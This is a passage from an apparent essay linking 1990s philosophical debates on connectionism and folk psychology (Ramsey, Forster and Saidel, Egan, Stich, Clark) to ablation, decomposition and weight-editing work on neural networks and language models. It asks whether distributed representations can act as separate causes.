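Some philosophers argued in the 1990s that items stored in the same units and connections can still act as separate causes. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that whenever the units and connections that encode one item are active, every other item they encode must be active too. Forster and Saidel offered a counterexample, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple network in which one could add or delete a single representation even though it was stored in a distributed way.

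Defenders of the 1990 argument answered that no part of this model was both distributed and causally separate. The rose and steak matrix avoids this objection because its two memories share every nonzero weight and one can still subtract either of them. But it is a single linear map that somebody built by adding the memories together. The pieces for "np" and "pd" are a more serious example because they come from a trained language model. To answer the objection fully, though, researchers would have to show that those pieces overlap on weights that matter to both.

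In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes a test, proposed by the philosopher Andy Clark, that closely resembles ablation. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without the belief. Someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Clark thought this test could identify individual beliefs as causes without anyone having to find a separate part of the network for each one.

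Stich objected that the test fails when there are backups. Suppose Inspector Clouseau remembers that the morning train is out of service and concludes that the butler is lying. If Clouseau had not known about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Under the test, his belief about the train would then have played no role, even though it was the one he used.

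Decomposition methods face the same difficulty when a network has redundant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey's check can reveal that a backup exists, because removing the train belief would have an effect once the hotel belief was gone too. It doesn't show which of the two was at work in the intact system. In a network, researchers can also measure how strongly each piece responds to an input, whether or not the output depends on that piece. A backup that stays inactive until the main mechanism fails would have an activation near zero. If both are active at once, both contributed, which is also possible in the common-sense view of beliefs.

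In her own, more radical reply, Egan accepted that many connectionist networks have no distinct part for each proposition, but denied that a belief needs one to be a cause. She pointed out that the gene responsible for sickle cell anemia has a definite role in molecular genetics, although the chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Likewise, beliefs could be distinct states in a psychological theory without corresponding to distinct structures in a network. She suggested that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain the beliefs a person holds over time, and that its hidden activations may explain the beliefs at work at a given moment. Her view places lasting beliefs in the weights, as parameter decomposition would, but does not require that anyone be able to separate them.

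Egan also doubted that people acquire or lose beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. So a fair test of a cut in the weights would allow closely connected propositions to disappear along with the target, and would check that distant ones remained. The editing experiments mostly did the second check, showing that other text was unaffected, but did not test which related facts disappeared with the target.

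If Egan is right, a network could fail all six tests and still have beliefs. Stich himself came to think that such evidence would not settle whether beliefs exist. He argued that beliefs might still exist even if common sense were wrong about how they work, because nobody has a theory of reference that specifies how wrong a description can be before it refers to nothing.
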